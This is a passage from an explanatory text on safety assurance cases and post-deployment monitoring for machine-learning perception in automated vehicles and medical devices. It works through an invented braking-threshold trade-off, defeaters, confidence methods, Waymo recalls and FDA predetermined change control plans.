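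The overall share of pedestrians missed rises from 0.85% to 1.03%, but adults at night account for 15 of the 18 extra misses, although they make up only 30% of the test.

The 0.001 in the last row of the record is the break-even point. If 400 ghost brakings caused only 0.4 serious injuries, the change would cause as much harm as it prevents. Even if the loss at night is at its upper limit, the change would prevent more harm than it causes, because about 3 extra misses would cause 0.6 serious injuries, fewer than the 0.8 prevented.

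The decision is weakest on road workers. Two of the 15 adults newly missed at night wore reflective workwear, and the night test included only 40 such people. That is a loss of 5 percentage points, but the true loss could be as high as 15 points. The team had not defined workwear as a slice in advance, so no tolerance applied. A reader could reasonably conclude that the head of vehicle safety should have waited for more data.

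### The matching argument in GSN

In the assurance case, the trade-off becomes a claim of its own, with the following structure:

- Main claim: raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 is a justified exchange between the two safety goals.
- Context: release 6, its operating conditions, and the limits and tolerances of 3 February.
- Strategy: argue separately over the limits, the losses, the balance of harm, the alternatives and the people affected.
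- Claim 1: the braking function meets its limit on every slice. Evidence: the test report of 20 February.
- Claim 2: no slice loses more than its tolerance. Evidence: the comparison of both thresholds on the same encounters.
- Claim 3: the change prevents more harm than it causes. Evidence: the harm calculation. Assumption: each ghost braking causes between 0.002 and 0.02 serious injuries.
- Claim 4: no rejected option meets every limit and tolerance. Evidence: the tests and analysis of those options.
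- Claim 5: no group of pedestrians bears an unacceptable share of the loss. This claim has no evidence yet, and the doubt about reflective workwear counts against it.

An ordinary assurance case would contain only claim 1. Following Despotou and Kelly's structure also means attaching this fragment as context to the arguments for both safety goals, so that anyone who reads about missed pedestrians learns about the trade-off.

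### How AMLAS and the BIG argument handle trade-offs

In AMLAS, developers record trade-offs mainly in the log they keep during the learning stage. The finished argument's top claim is only that the model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. Two models with different trade-offs could both support that claim, so a reader has to open the log to learn that the developers made a choice.

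*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts AMLAS inside a larger structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. An argument about the whole system sits above the argument about the model, and an ethics argument sits above both. The ethics argument covers benefit, harm, human autonomy and justice, with transparency in support.

Trade-offs belong to the justice argument, whose main claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. To support this claim, the team has to show that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, that any trade-offs are justified, and that no group has an unacceptable combination of roles, such as bearing all of the risk and getting none of the benefit.

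For the threshold change, these claims direct attention to people who walk at night, especially road workers. In *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023) discuss similar trade-offs between concerns that have no common measure, and note that maximising overall safety can conflict with treating particular groups ethically.

The BIG argument is less specific about a conflict between two safety goals. Its wildfire example requires the system to detect 95% of active fires and to raise no more false alerts than the current service, which averages 52 a month. A system that detects 95% of fires with 10 false alerts a month would pass, and so would one that detects 99% with 50, but the example contains no claim about how to choose between them. A team can add a trade-off argument at this level and refer to it from the justice argument.

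Another example from Habli and colleagues shows how a trade-off can be hidden in training. A model recommended doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. It proposed large, sudden dose changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After researchers changed the model's inputs and added a penalty for such changes to the loss function, the rate fell to 8%. A multiplier, λ₂, sets the strength of the penalty and therefore how much flexibility the model loses. The example omits the value of λ₂ and any measure of how patients might be worse off, so it would be incomplete as a trade-off record.

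### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt part of an assurance case, and it often begins with "unless". For example, if the case claims that the car detects enough adults at night, a defeater might be "unless those in reflective workwear are much harder to detect". Writing the doubt into the case gives later readers something specific to resolve.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* groups defeaters into seven categories. The table applies them to the threshold change.

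| Category | Invented defeater |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Fewer ghost brakings near bridges do not make the whole car safer |
| Context | More people walk at night in winter than the harm calculation assumes |
| Evidence validity | The night test includes only 40 people in reflective workwear |
| Requirements | The 3% limit at night dates from a car with a lower top speed |
| Structure | The backup radar shares a power supply with the camera |
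| Adversarial | Someone wears a pattern that lowers their score to just below 0.65 |
| Uncertainty | Nobody has a reliable figure for injuries caused by ghost braking |

Researchers at Iowa State University built the taxonomy by searching papers from 2004 to 2024. They found usable defeaters in only ten, which covered six safety arguments, including their own work on drones. Two of the researchers coded the defeaters independently and then agreed on the categories. They also tried the taxonomy on a new drone case but did not test whether it helps other people find more problems. The categories overlap, and the researchers warn that a fixed list may discourage people from looking for new kinds of defeater, so it is better to use the list after an open search than before it.

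Members of the same group later developed a standard form for each doubt. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for good documentation, such as naming the source of a defeater, stating its assumptions and preserving arguments that reviewers rejected. A card has an identifier, version, date and status, followed by six questions:

- What part of the case does the defeater challenge?
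- Why does it matter, and how severe is it?
- Who found it, and with what expertise or tool?
- When does it arise?
- Where in the system and its surroundings does it apply?
- How will the team monitor or reduce it, and what risk remains?

Because each card has its own history, a doubt can outlast the release in which someone raised it. The card for reflective workwear might develop like this:

| Release | Status | Reason |
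|---|---|---|
| 6 | Open | The higher threshold newly missed 2 of 40 people in workwear |
| 7 | Mitigated | A retrained model misses 6 of 600, which is within the night limit |
| 8 | Open again | A new camera changes the images, so the test of release 7 no longer settles the doubt |

Without the card, the engineers working on release 8 might not know that workwear had been a problem. To make this work, the team has to link each "mitigated" status to the evidence behind it and reopen the card when that evidence no longer applies.

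Gohar and colleagues filled in cards for a drone and a DNA circuit, and published twelve more covering seven systems. They found several defeaters in the literature too vague to use, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." But they wrote the example cards themselves and have not yet run a user study, so the effort of keeping cards and their effect on reviews are unknown.

The drone card shows both the value and the limits of the format. It records a defeater for the claim that a drone reliably detects nearby aircraft. The original argument relied on several sensors for redundancy, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors. The proposed remedy, keeping the camera from pointing close to the sun, addresses glare but not radar clutter, which the card also lists as a cause. In addition, the card links the defeater to claim C3.2, while the paper's text links it to G1.2. Software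 could catch this mismatch, but noticing that the remedy leaves out radar clutter requires a knowledgeable reader.

### Uncertainty in context, evidence and inference

Reviewers can find defeaters more easily if they know where an argument can be uncertain. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses an earlier method that separates the safety argument from a confidence argument about how far to trust it. The confidence argument covers the context, the evidence and the inference from the evidence to the claim. The table summarises the paper's analysis of an input filter for pedestrian detection.

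| Part of the argument | What the author asserts | Source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The stated conditions and assumptions are valid | Engineers cannot precisely define which inputs count as unlike the training data |
| Evidence | The results are trustworthy and relevant | Such inputs are rare, so it is hard to measure how well the filter handles them |
| Inference | The evidence really supports the claim | Unusual inputs may not cause many of the dangerous errors |

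The context matters because SMIRK's filter, which rejects unfamiliar inputs, can also reject relevant ones. The construction worker was within the system's operating conditions but looked unlike the people in its training data.

Burton and Herd also grade uncertainty on a four-level scale by the economist Sheila Dow:

1. Randomness in the world, which a team can describe with a variance.
2. Uncertainty about a probability, which it can describe with a confidence interval.
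3. Doubt about whether the evidence is complete.
4. Doubt about whether the team understands how the system and its surroundings work.

Uncertainty is harder to express as a number at higher levels. The two sides of a trade-off can be uncertain at different levels. In the example, the team has a confidence interval for the extra misses at night, but its estimate of injuries from ghost braking depends on which accidents people report and how they identify the cause. More test images would narrow the interval but not improve the injury estimate.

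A further gap lies between measured and actual failure rates:

measured rate = failures in the test / test cases

actual rate = Σ P(i) · F(i), summed over all inputs i

P(i) is the probability of meeting input i on the road, and F(i) is 1 if the model fails on i and 0 otherwise. The measured rate treats every test case as equally likely. In the threshold example, adults at night make up 30% of the pedestrian test, and the overall miss rate rises by 0.18 points. If real encounters were 60% adults at night, 30% adults by day and 10% children, the same model with the same error rates in each slice would have a rise of about 0.32 points, almost twice as large.

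Burton and Herd include a claim that improving one property must not unacceptably degrade others, and a trade-off record can provide the evidence for it. They conclude that no convincing safety argument is possible with current methods if the environment, the task and the model's behaviour are all highly uncertain. Their analysis is conceptual, and they leave applying it to a range of real systems for future work.

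### Whether one confidence number helps

Some methods assign a confidence value to each part of an assurance case and combine the values into a single number, for example with Bayesian probability. This makes authors state how sure they are, and it could help software flag a case when new data weaken it. For a trade-off, however, the combined number can hide the change that a reader needs to see.

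Suppose a team is 90% confident that missed pedestrians are within their limit and 90% confident that ghost braking is within its limit. If the doubts are independent, the team's confidence that both claims are true is 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. After an update, confidence in the claim about missed pedestrians falls to 82%, and confidence in the claim about ghost braking rises to 99%. The combined confidence is still about 81% (0.82 × 0.99).

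Burton and Herd point out that these methods also need reliable confidence values for each part, and that those values depend on subjective judgement. Gohar and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. Even an honestly reported confidence of 82% is ambiguous, because it could mean that the measured miss rate is close to its limit or that the team has too little data.

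Separate figures for each claim are more useful than one combined figure, provided the assurance case explains where they come from. The team can then compare the same claim across releases without letting a gain on one goal cancel a loss on the other.

### Cases that justify decisions already made

A more basic criticism is that teams write assurance cases to defend what they have already decided. UK Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as an argument "intended to justify" that a system is acceptably safe. The model may be finished and the launch date fixed before anyone writes the case. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, then makes the team more likely to find favourable results than unfavourable ones.

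Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept much of this. They acknowledge that a case can degenerate into paperwork that does little for safety. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this danger. They also cite critics, including the engineer Nancy Leveson, who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Habli and colleagues write that organisations adopt safety cases because the approach seems sensible, not because studies have conclusively shown that it works.

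One option is to write the argument before the tests, so that it can influence the design and cannot be fitted to the results. Despotou and Kelly explain that Defence Standard 00-56 called for at least three versions of the case, written after the requirements review, after the initial design and before the system enters service. When models are updated often, however, the final version for one release is also the starting point for the next, so the team has to set new tolerances before each test.

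Another reply is to look for defeaters, which are reasons why the case might be wrong. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* quotes the computer scientist John Rushby and colleagues, who suggest that a systematic search for defeaters may counteract confirmation bias. This is plausible but unproven, and the search can also be biased. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts, resolves them and omits the serious ones. They suggest using failure histories to find defeaters automatically and having outsiders assess the case.

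Neither reply removes the bias, but a team can make it easier to detect. If the team dates its tolerances, reviewers can check whether it chose them before it had the results. The team can also ask someone who did not work on the change to write the best case for a rejected option. In the threshold example, that person would probably have noticed the road workers.

### Signs of a bad record

Several warning signs are visible without any knowledge of machine learning:

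- The team set a tolerance after seeing the results, or did not date it. A loss of 0.9 points under a tolerance of 1.0 means little if the tolerance was 0.5 the day before the test.

- The record gives the gain for a particular slice but the loss only as an average. "False braking near bridges fell by two thirds, and overall detection remained above 98%" could describe the threshold change without mentioning people on foot at night.

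- The gain and the loss are in different units, such as ghost brakings per hour and misses per image, with no conversion between them.

- The only rejected options are ones that nobody would have chosen, such as switching off the brakes altogether.

- A weight has no source. If a miss counts as 25 ghost brakings, a reader should be able to find out who chose 25, on what evidence, and whether 15 would have changed the decision.

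- "The team" accepted the risk, or the person who accepted it also proposed the change.

- The condition for reopening the decision is too vague to trigger anything, such as "if performance becomes unacceptable".

- Every defeater was closed on the day of release, or the open ones disappeared when the version number changed.

- Successive records accept small losses on the same slice, and nobody has added them up.

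- The record promises a safeguard without defining it. Despotou and Kelly reproduce a passage from a real safety case about hazards associated with warnings. It states that operating limits "will need to be introduced" while someone gathers more data, but not what the limits are, who will set them or what result would allow their removal.

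## Monitoring the deployed model and revising the case

The record for the higher braking threshold ended with conditions for reopening the decision. Those conditions are useful only if someone collects data from the road to check whether they have been met. The team can use the same data to test claims it could only partly support before release, such as how well the detector finds people in reflective workwear. If the data contradict a claim, the team has to revise the case, the model or both.

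### An indicator for each side of the trade-off

When a safety performance indicator (SPI) crosses its threshold, the claim it is tied to is in doubt. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) takes this idea from UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products. The paper distinguishes leading indicators, which give early warning (e.g. detection errors), from lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened (e.g. accidents).

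A trade-off needs at least one indicator for the gain and one for the loss. The table adds these indicators to the invented example in which the threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

| Part of the record | Indicator | Reopen the decision if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Gain: less false braking near bridges | Share of bridge scenes in which the car brakes for nothing | Above 2% |
| Loss: more missed adults at night | Share missed in a labelled random sample of night recordings | Above 3% |
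| Open doubt: people in reflective workwear | The same share, for people in workwear | Above 3% |
| Assumption: at least 0.002 serious injuries per ghost braking | Serious injuries per ghost braking | Below 0.001 |

The drop in ghost brakings will show up much sooner than the rise in missed pedestrians. The harm calculation predicted 400 fewer ghost brakings and 2 more missed pedestrians a year across the fleet. If conditions on the road resemble those in the test, ghost brakings will fall from about 60 a month to 26, which the team will notice within weeks. Missed pedestrians will rise from about 9 a year to 11. Even with a complete record of misses, the team would need about 14 years of data before the change and 14 after it for an even chance of confirming the rise with 95% confidence.

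The injury indicator has the same problem. At an average of 0.002 serious injuries each, the remaining 314 ghost brakings a year would cause fewer than one serious injury, so the team would have to use accident data from many fleets.

### Why missed detections leave fewer traces

Ghost braking is easier to find in recordings than a missed pedestrian. When the car brakes, the log stores the time, and anyone who watches the recording can see that the road was clear. When the detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no output, so nothing marks the recording for review unless a collision follows.

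Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so a monitor cannot use the detector's raw confidence scores to find errors. They also point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless, while some familiar ones are not. Counting the objects that an input filter rejects is therefore a poor way to estimate how many the detector misses.

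The team has to look for misses in other ways, each with its own gaps:

- The driver brakes hard for a pedestrian and the system does not. This finds only pedestrians whom the driver noticed.
- Radar reports an object where the camera model reports nothing. Heavy rain may affect both.
- The detector first reports a pedestrian at 15 metres who had been in plain view since 60 metres. Late detections give early warning, but they leave out anyone the detector never found.
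- A larger model, too slow for use in the car, re-examines stored recordings. It may have the same weaknesses if its training images were similar.
- People label a random sample of recordings. This is slow, but it is the only method on the list that estimates the miss rate without favouring cases that something else had already noticed.

It is practical to label a large enough sample for the night indicator. If the true miss rate is 2%, about 1,600 independent encounters give an 80% chance of showing that it is below 3%. However, the cars must upload randomly chosen recordings, not only those triggered by an event.

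### What sends the argument back for revision

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes a life cycle for safety arguments about automated vehicles. In the first phase, baselining, the team adopts a general argument framework that could fit many systems. In the second, evolution, the team adapts this framework to its own vehicle by filling in placeholders, removing irrelevant parts and adding missing ones. The third, continuous maintenance, starts when the vehicle enters service.

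Their example is an automated truck that drives between logistics hubs and must not operate in heavy snow. One claim is that the truck correctly recognises snowfall, and a suitable SPI is how often it fails to. If the SPI crosses its threshold, engineers look for the root cause, which determines how much of the argument they have to revise:

1. Recalibration. The argument is sound, but the threshold or an assumption behind it was wrong, and the team corrects it.
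2. Structural update. The truck really does miss heavy snow too often. The team restricts the operating conditions or changes the sensors, and rewrites the argument to match.
3. Meta-structural update. The general framework itself has a gap, which the team also closes for future projects. In the example, the framework covered detecting that the truck had left its operating conditions but had no claim that the truck would then carry out a safe stop.

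New laws, standards and safety mechanisms can also prompt revisions to the case, but Loba and colleagues expect field data to be the main cause.

They also expect that many violations early in commercial operation will need only recalibration. This is reasonable because early thresholds are partly guesses, but it also gives a team under pressure an easy way to clear a violation by relaxing the threshold. Relaxing a threshold should therefore need the same justification and approval as relaxing a tolerance in a release test.

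Loba and colleagues insist that the argument must never be invalid after deployment. But an SPI violation may reveal that a claim has been false for weeks, so the team also needs an interim measure while it investigates, such as restricting where the truck may drive. Loba and colleagues base the life cycle on published work and expert opinion and illustrate it with this small example, but they do not test it on a vehicle in service.

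### Updating confidence while the system runs

An SPI with a threshold gives only a yes or a no. Herd and Heinemann propose updating the level of confidence in a claim as evidence arrives. They use subjective logic, which represents belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u) separately. Suppose a monitor has made r favourable and s unfavourable observations. The method adds a fixed weight W, usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false, to get a total N. Each value is then a share of that total:

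b = r / N, d = s / N, u = W / N

The three shares add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. It is 0.17 after nine successes in 10 observations and 0.002 after 900 successes in 1,000.

Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. Before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In operation, a monitor checks ten frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The update adds the new evidence to the old, then applies a "refuting challenger", an operator that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations and leaves uncertainty unchanged. *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) introduced this operator.

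The table shows one worked update for an invented window with eight good frames and two violations, assuming that the challenger moves a share of belief equal to the window's disbelief, here one sixth.

| Step | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim before the update | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Evidence from the window | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Claim after adding the evidence | 0.955 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
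| Claim after the penalty | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.001 |

Adding the evidence barely changes the belief, because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. The penalty then lowers the belief by 16 points. Herd and Heinemann chose this rule because it responds quickly, and they state that it departs from ordinary Bayesian updating, so the result is better read as an alarm level than as the probability that the claim is true.

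How quickly belief recovers depends on a judgement about how much initial uncertainty to include. If each update starts from the previous result, belief in this example returns to its original level after about 890 windows without a violation. Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty at the start to allow for doubts about the test data. With a starting belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.10, the same bad window would reduce belief to 0.70, and four windows without a violation would restore it.

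The monitor also counts some frames as successes when they should not raise confidence. A frame with no cones counts as a success, so confidence rises on an empty road. A frame in which the detector misses four of ten cones also counts, although the claim rests on a test in which the detector found 95.7% of the cones.

Herd and Heinemann ran the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. When some cones hid others and the detector missed several, belief fell at once and recovered slowly. Belief rose during a drive without violations, and a short night drive left considerable uncertainty. The method behaved as designed, but Herd and Heinemann did not compare it with a simpler alarm or test whether it leads to better decisions. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on the road does not have. The calculation also treats successive windows as independent, though a hidden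 cone often stays hidden from one window to the next.

In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) proposes Certus, an alternative to purely numerical confidence. An assessor can use it to express belief in words, such as "very high", and make that belief depend on the value of an indicator.

### CUBICS: separate estimates for separate situations

A single confidence value for a whole claim can hide the conditions in which a detector fails. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operating conditions into situations and estimate performance in each.

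1. Engineers choose the conditions that matter. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations.
2. Each success or failure updates the counts for its situation. If the situation is unclear, the software divides the observation. With an 80% chance of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.
3. For an overall estimate, the software weights each situation by how often it occurs and carries forward the uncertainty about both performance and frequency.

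The first test simulated 5,000 observations with known failure rates. The estimates converged on the true rates but stayed less certain for rare situations. The situation was always known, however, so the simulation did not test how unclear observations are divided.

In the second test, Herd and colleagues applied CUBICS to a current object detector, YOLOv12, on labelled images from the BDD100K driving collection. The table shows some of the results for people.

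| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

Weighting the situations gave the same overall rate as simple pooling, 65.3%, but 21 times the uncertainty, because simple pooling doesn't show how little data some situations have.

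Herd and colleagues' figures suggest that detection is poor in fog at dawn or dusk, although they present it as looking adequate but needing more testing. If the 22 observations are independent, the detection rate is probably between 10% and 44%, well below the rate in clear daylight. The people observed may come from only a few images, so more data would help, but a team should restrict use in such fog while collecting it.

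Misidentifying the situation makes bad conditions look better. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned clear-weather results to fog, estimated performance in fog rose, but they concluded that moderate errors would not change the ranking of situations. The error in the estimate can still be large for a rare situation. Suppose 10% of observations occur in fog, and the detector fails in 20% of those and 1% of the others. If the software always gives the correct situation a weight of 80% and the other a weight of 20%, the estimated failure rate in fog is 6.8% instead of 20%.

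The method gives old and new observations equal weight, and Herd and colleagues warn that outdated ones can make the estimates overconfident. After retraining, the old success and failure counts describe a different detector, so the team should restart them and keep only the data on how often each situation occurs. The number of situations also doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions give 1,024.

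The published results cover only missed detections, so a braking team would need a second set of counts for false alarms. The results also come from images that people had already labelled. On the road, the team would have to find the misses before CUBICS could count them.

### Shadow mode, staged release and rollback

In shadow mode, a candidate model processes live data from the road but cannot control the car. This is a good way to find false alarms, since the team can look for cases where the candidate would have braked but the car drove on and nothing was in its path. Misses are harder to find. The team can examine cases where the deployed model braked and the candidate would not have, but this comparison does not reveal a pedestrian whom both models miss.

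Shadow mode also cannot show the effects of the candidate's own decisions. Once the incumbent brakes, the candidate receives images from a slowing car, even though the candidate might not have braked. The team cannot see how a following driver would have responded to the candidate's braking.

In a staged release, the candidate model first controls a small part of the fleet. The team should compare those cars with cars still using the incumbent in the same places and weeks, because a comparison with last month would mix the effect of the update with changes in weather and traffic. The stage must also include the conditions that matter, since a trial during the summer holidays provides little evidence about school buses or snow.

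A release stage without incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain that if a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about 50%. Full release multiplies the exposure, so the chance of avoiding failure falls. They argue that confidence must come largely from evidence gathered before operation, which a staged release can supplement but not replace.

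Rollback restores the previous model if the new one causes trouble. It fails if the old model no longer works with the current cameras, maps or other software, so the team has to test rollback as well. Rollback also brings back any danger the update removed. If a release contains ten changes and one is harmful, rolling back the release undoes the other nine too.

Sometimes no earlier version is safe to restore. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so rollback could not have helped. Instead, on the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding.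 It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

### Waymo's school-bus update

A software release by Waymo in August 2025 created a safety problem by bringing two goals into conflict. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. Waymo's cars also had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, these features were not new, but the release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking a priority vehicle, and those cars drove on.

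The release was dated 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause, and on 30 October Waymo decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule. It installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, with 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

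A small staged release could easily have missed the problem. The 12 citations fell within 51 days. If they were spread evenly over the fleet, a two-week trial with 5% of the cars would have had about an 85% chance of producing no citations. An SPI for passing stopped buses would have been more likely to reveal the problem, since the first known case did not lead to a citation.

It is less clear whether the fix worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

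Incidents continued in the new year. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations, the latest on 12 January. In that incident, the car stopped, other vehicles passed the bus, and the software queried a remote human assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The NTSB investigation page lists the probable cause as undetermined so far.

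On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under examination occurred after November 2025. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

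| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The August release caused cars to pass stopped school buses | Established by Waymo's own recall filing |
| Cars still passed stopped buses after Waymo had installed the fix | Established by the January incident and NHTSA's inquiry |
| The original software fault remained | Not established; a human error contributed to at least one later case |
| The problem ended in March 2026 | Inferred from the absence of citations, which do not capture every event |
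| The cars do better than human drivers | Waymo's claim; a comparison needs the number of stopped buses that each group met |
| The August release made the cars safer in other ways | Unknown; the filing does not give the purpose or benefits of the new prediction method |

Raw violation counts cannot support a comparison with human drivers, because human drivers meet far more school buses. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's schools recorded thousands of violations in the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

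### Waymo's fix for gates and chains

An earlier Waymo update reduced the risk of its cars hitting gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo released the improved software on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December. It filed the recall in May 2025, more than four months after the fleet had been updated.

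Waymo stated that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no rates before and after. The last listed collision happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the filing does not specify which software that car was using. The filing also gives no figures on unnecessary stops, which matter because a detector that responds more readily to thin chains might also make the car brake for shadows or cables. Readers can therefore accept that Waymo replaced the software, but they cannot judge how much the update reduced collisions or whether it led to more unnecessary stops.

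## What regulators and standards require when a model changes

No US federal regulator had to approve Waymo's August 2025 software before the company installed it. American vehicle manufacturers certify their own products, and NHTSA acts afterwards, often through a recall. By contrast, the manufacturer of an AI medical diagnostic tool usually needs a regulator's permission to sell it, and needs permission again for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Getting permission each time is slow for a model that changes every few months, so US law now lets the regulator approve some changes in advance. EU law has a similar provision.

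### The predetermined change control plan

Since December 2022, medical device manufacturers have been able to include a predetermined change control plan in their applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without applying again, provided that the device remains safe and effective (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*).

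FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and kept the decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its own plan once FDA has authorised it.

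1. Planned modifications. The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes and the reason for each. It states how often it expects to make them, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same update. Each change should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and the device must keep its intended use.

2. Modification protocol. This covers data collection, retraining, testing and installation. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. It compares each new version with both the original and the last modified version, which helps to limit accumulated loss over updates. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it. It may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

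3. Impact assessment. The manufacturer compares the original device with a version containing each change on its own. It weighs the benefits and risks, explains how the tests control those risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The table shows how the guidance treats common changes.

| Change | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|
| A minor change that would not have needed a new application | Documents it |
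| Retraining on more data of the same kind | Can include it in a plan |
| Adding a scanner or phone that meets listed specifications | Can include it in a plan |
| Improving performance for a subgroup the device already covers | Can include it in a plan |
| Using a new type of sensor that the plan does not list | Applies again |
| Offering a tool for doctors directly to patients | Applies again |
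| Making a planned change without following the protocol | Probably applies again |
| Changing the plan itself | Generally applies again |

The last two rows matter most in day-to-day work. In one of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains its ventilator software's model as planned but has to use a different method to establish the correct answers. Because this departs from the protocol, the manufacturer must submit a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan can also break the law, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

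The manufacturer keeps the test results and approvals in its quality system. FDA recommends that the manufacturer use the label to tell users that the device has a plan and, after an update, how the current version performs.

### FDA's example: reducing false alarms in intensive care

One of FDA's hypothetical devices monitors heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the reduction must be statistically significant, and sensitivity must pass a non-inferiority test against the original device.

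FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so these figures are invented. The original model detects 900 of 1,000 episodes, and the plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points. The retrained model misses 15 episodes that the original detected and detects 10 that the original missed, so the measured loss is 0.5 points. With 95% confidence, the true loss is below about 1.3 points. If false alarms have also fallen from eight to four per patient per day, the manufacturer can install the new model without asking FDA.

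A fall in false alarms from 8 to 7.5 would also pass if the test were large enough to rule out chance. The plan would then allow the same loss of sensitivity for a much smaller benefit. To prevent this, the manufacturer could set a minimum reduction in false alarms or make the tolerated loss depend on how much they fall.

In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no tests of predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again before it can advertise this ability.

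FDA's other examples handle competing properties in different ways.

| Hypothetical device | Planned improvement | Condition on other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms | Sensitivity stays within a margin of the original |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | More accurate detection | Sensitivity and specificity must both improve significantly |
| Cancer imaging system | Faster detection | Neither sensitivity nor specificity may fall below a set level |
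| Feeding-tube checker | Higher sensitivity | None stated |

The ultrasound plan rules out any trade-off between the two errors. The feeding-tube plan, as summarised, would allow the manufacturer to gain sensitivity just by lowering the decision threshold. The software moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue, so the extra false alarms would delay the reading of X-rays that do show a misplaced tube. FDA notes that a real plan would contain much more detail than these summaries.

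The guidance includes a question for manufacturers about how they will test that performance in one area, such as sensitivity, does not cause unacceptable degradation in another, such as specificity. But it gives no method for deciding how much degradation is unacceptable. The manufacturer proposes a limit, and FDA's reviewers accept it or ask for a different one.

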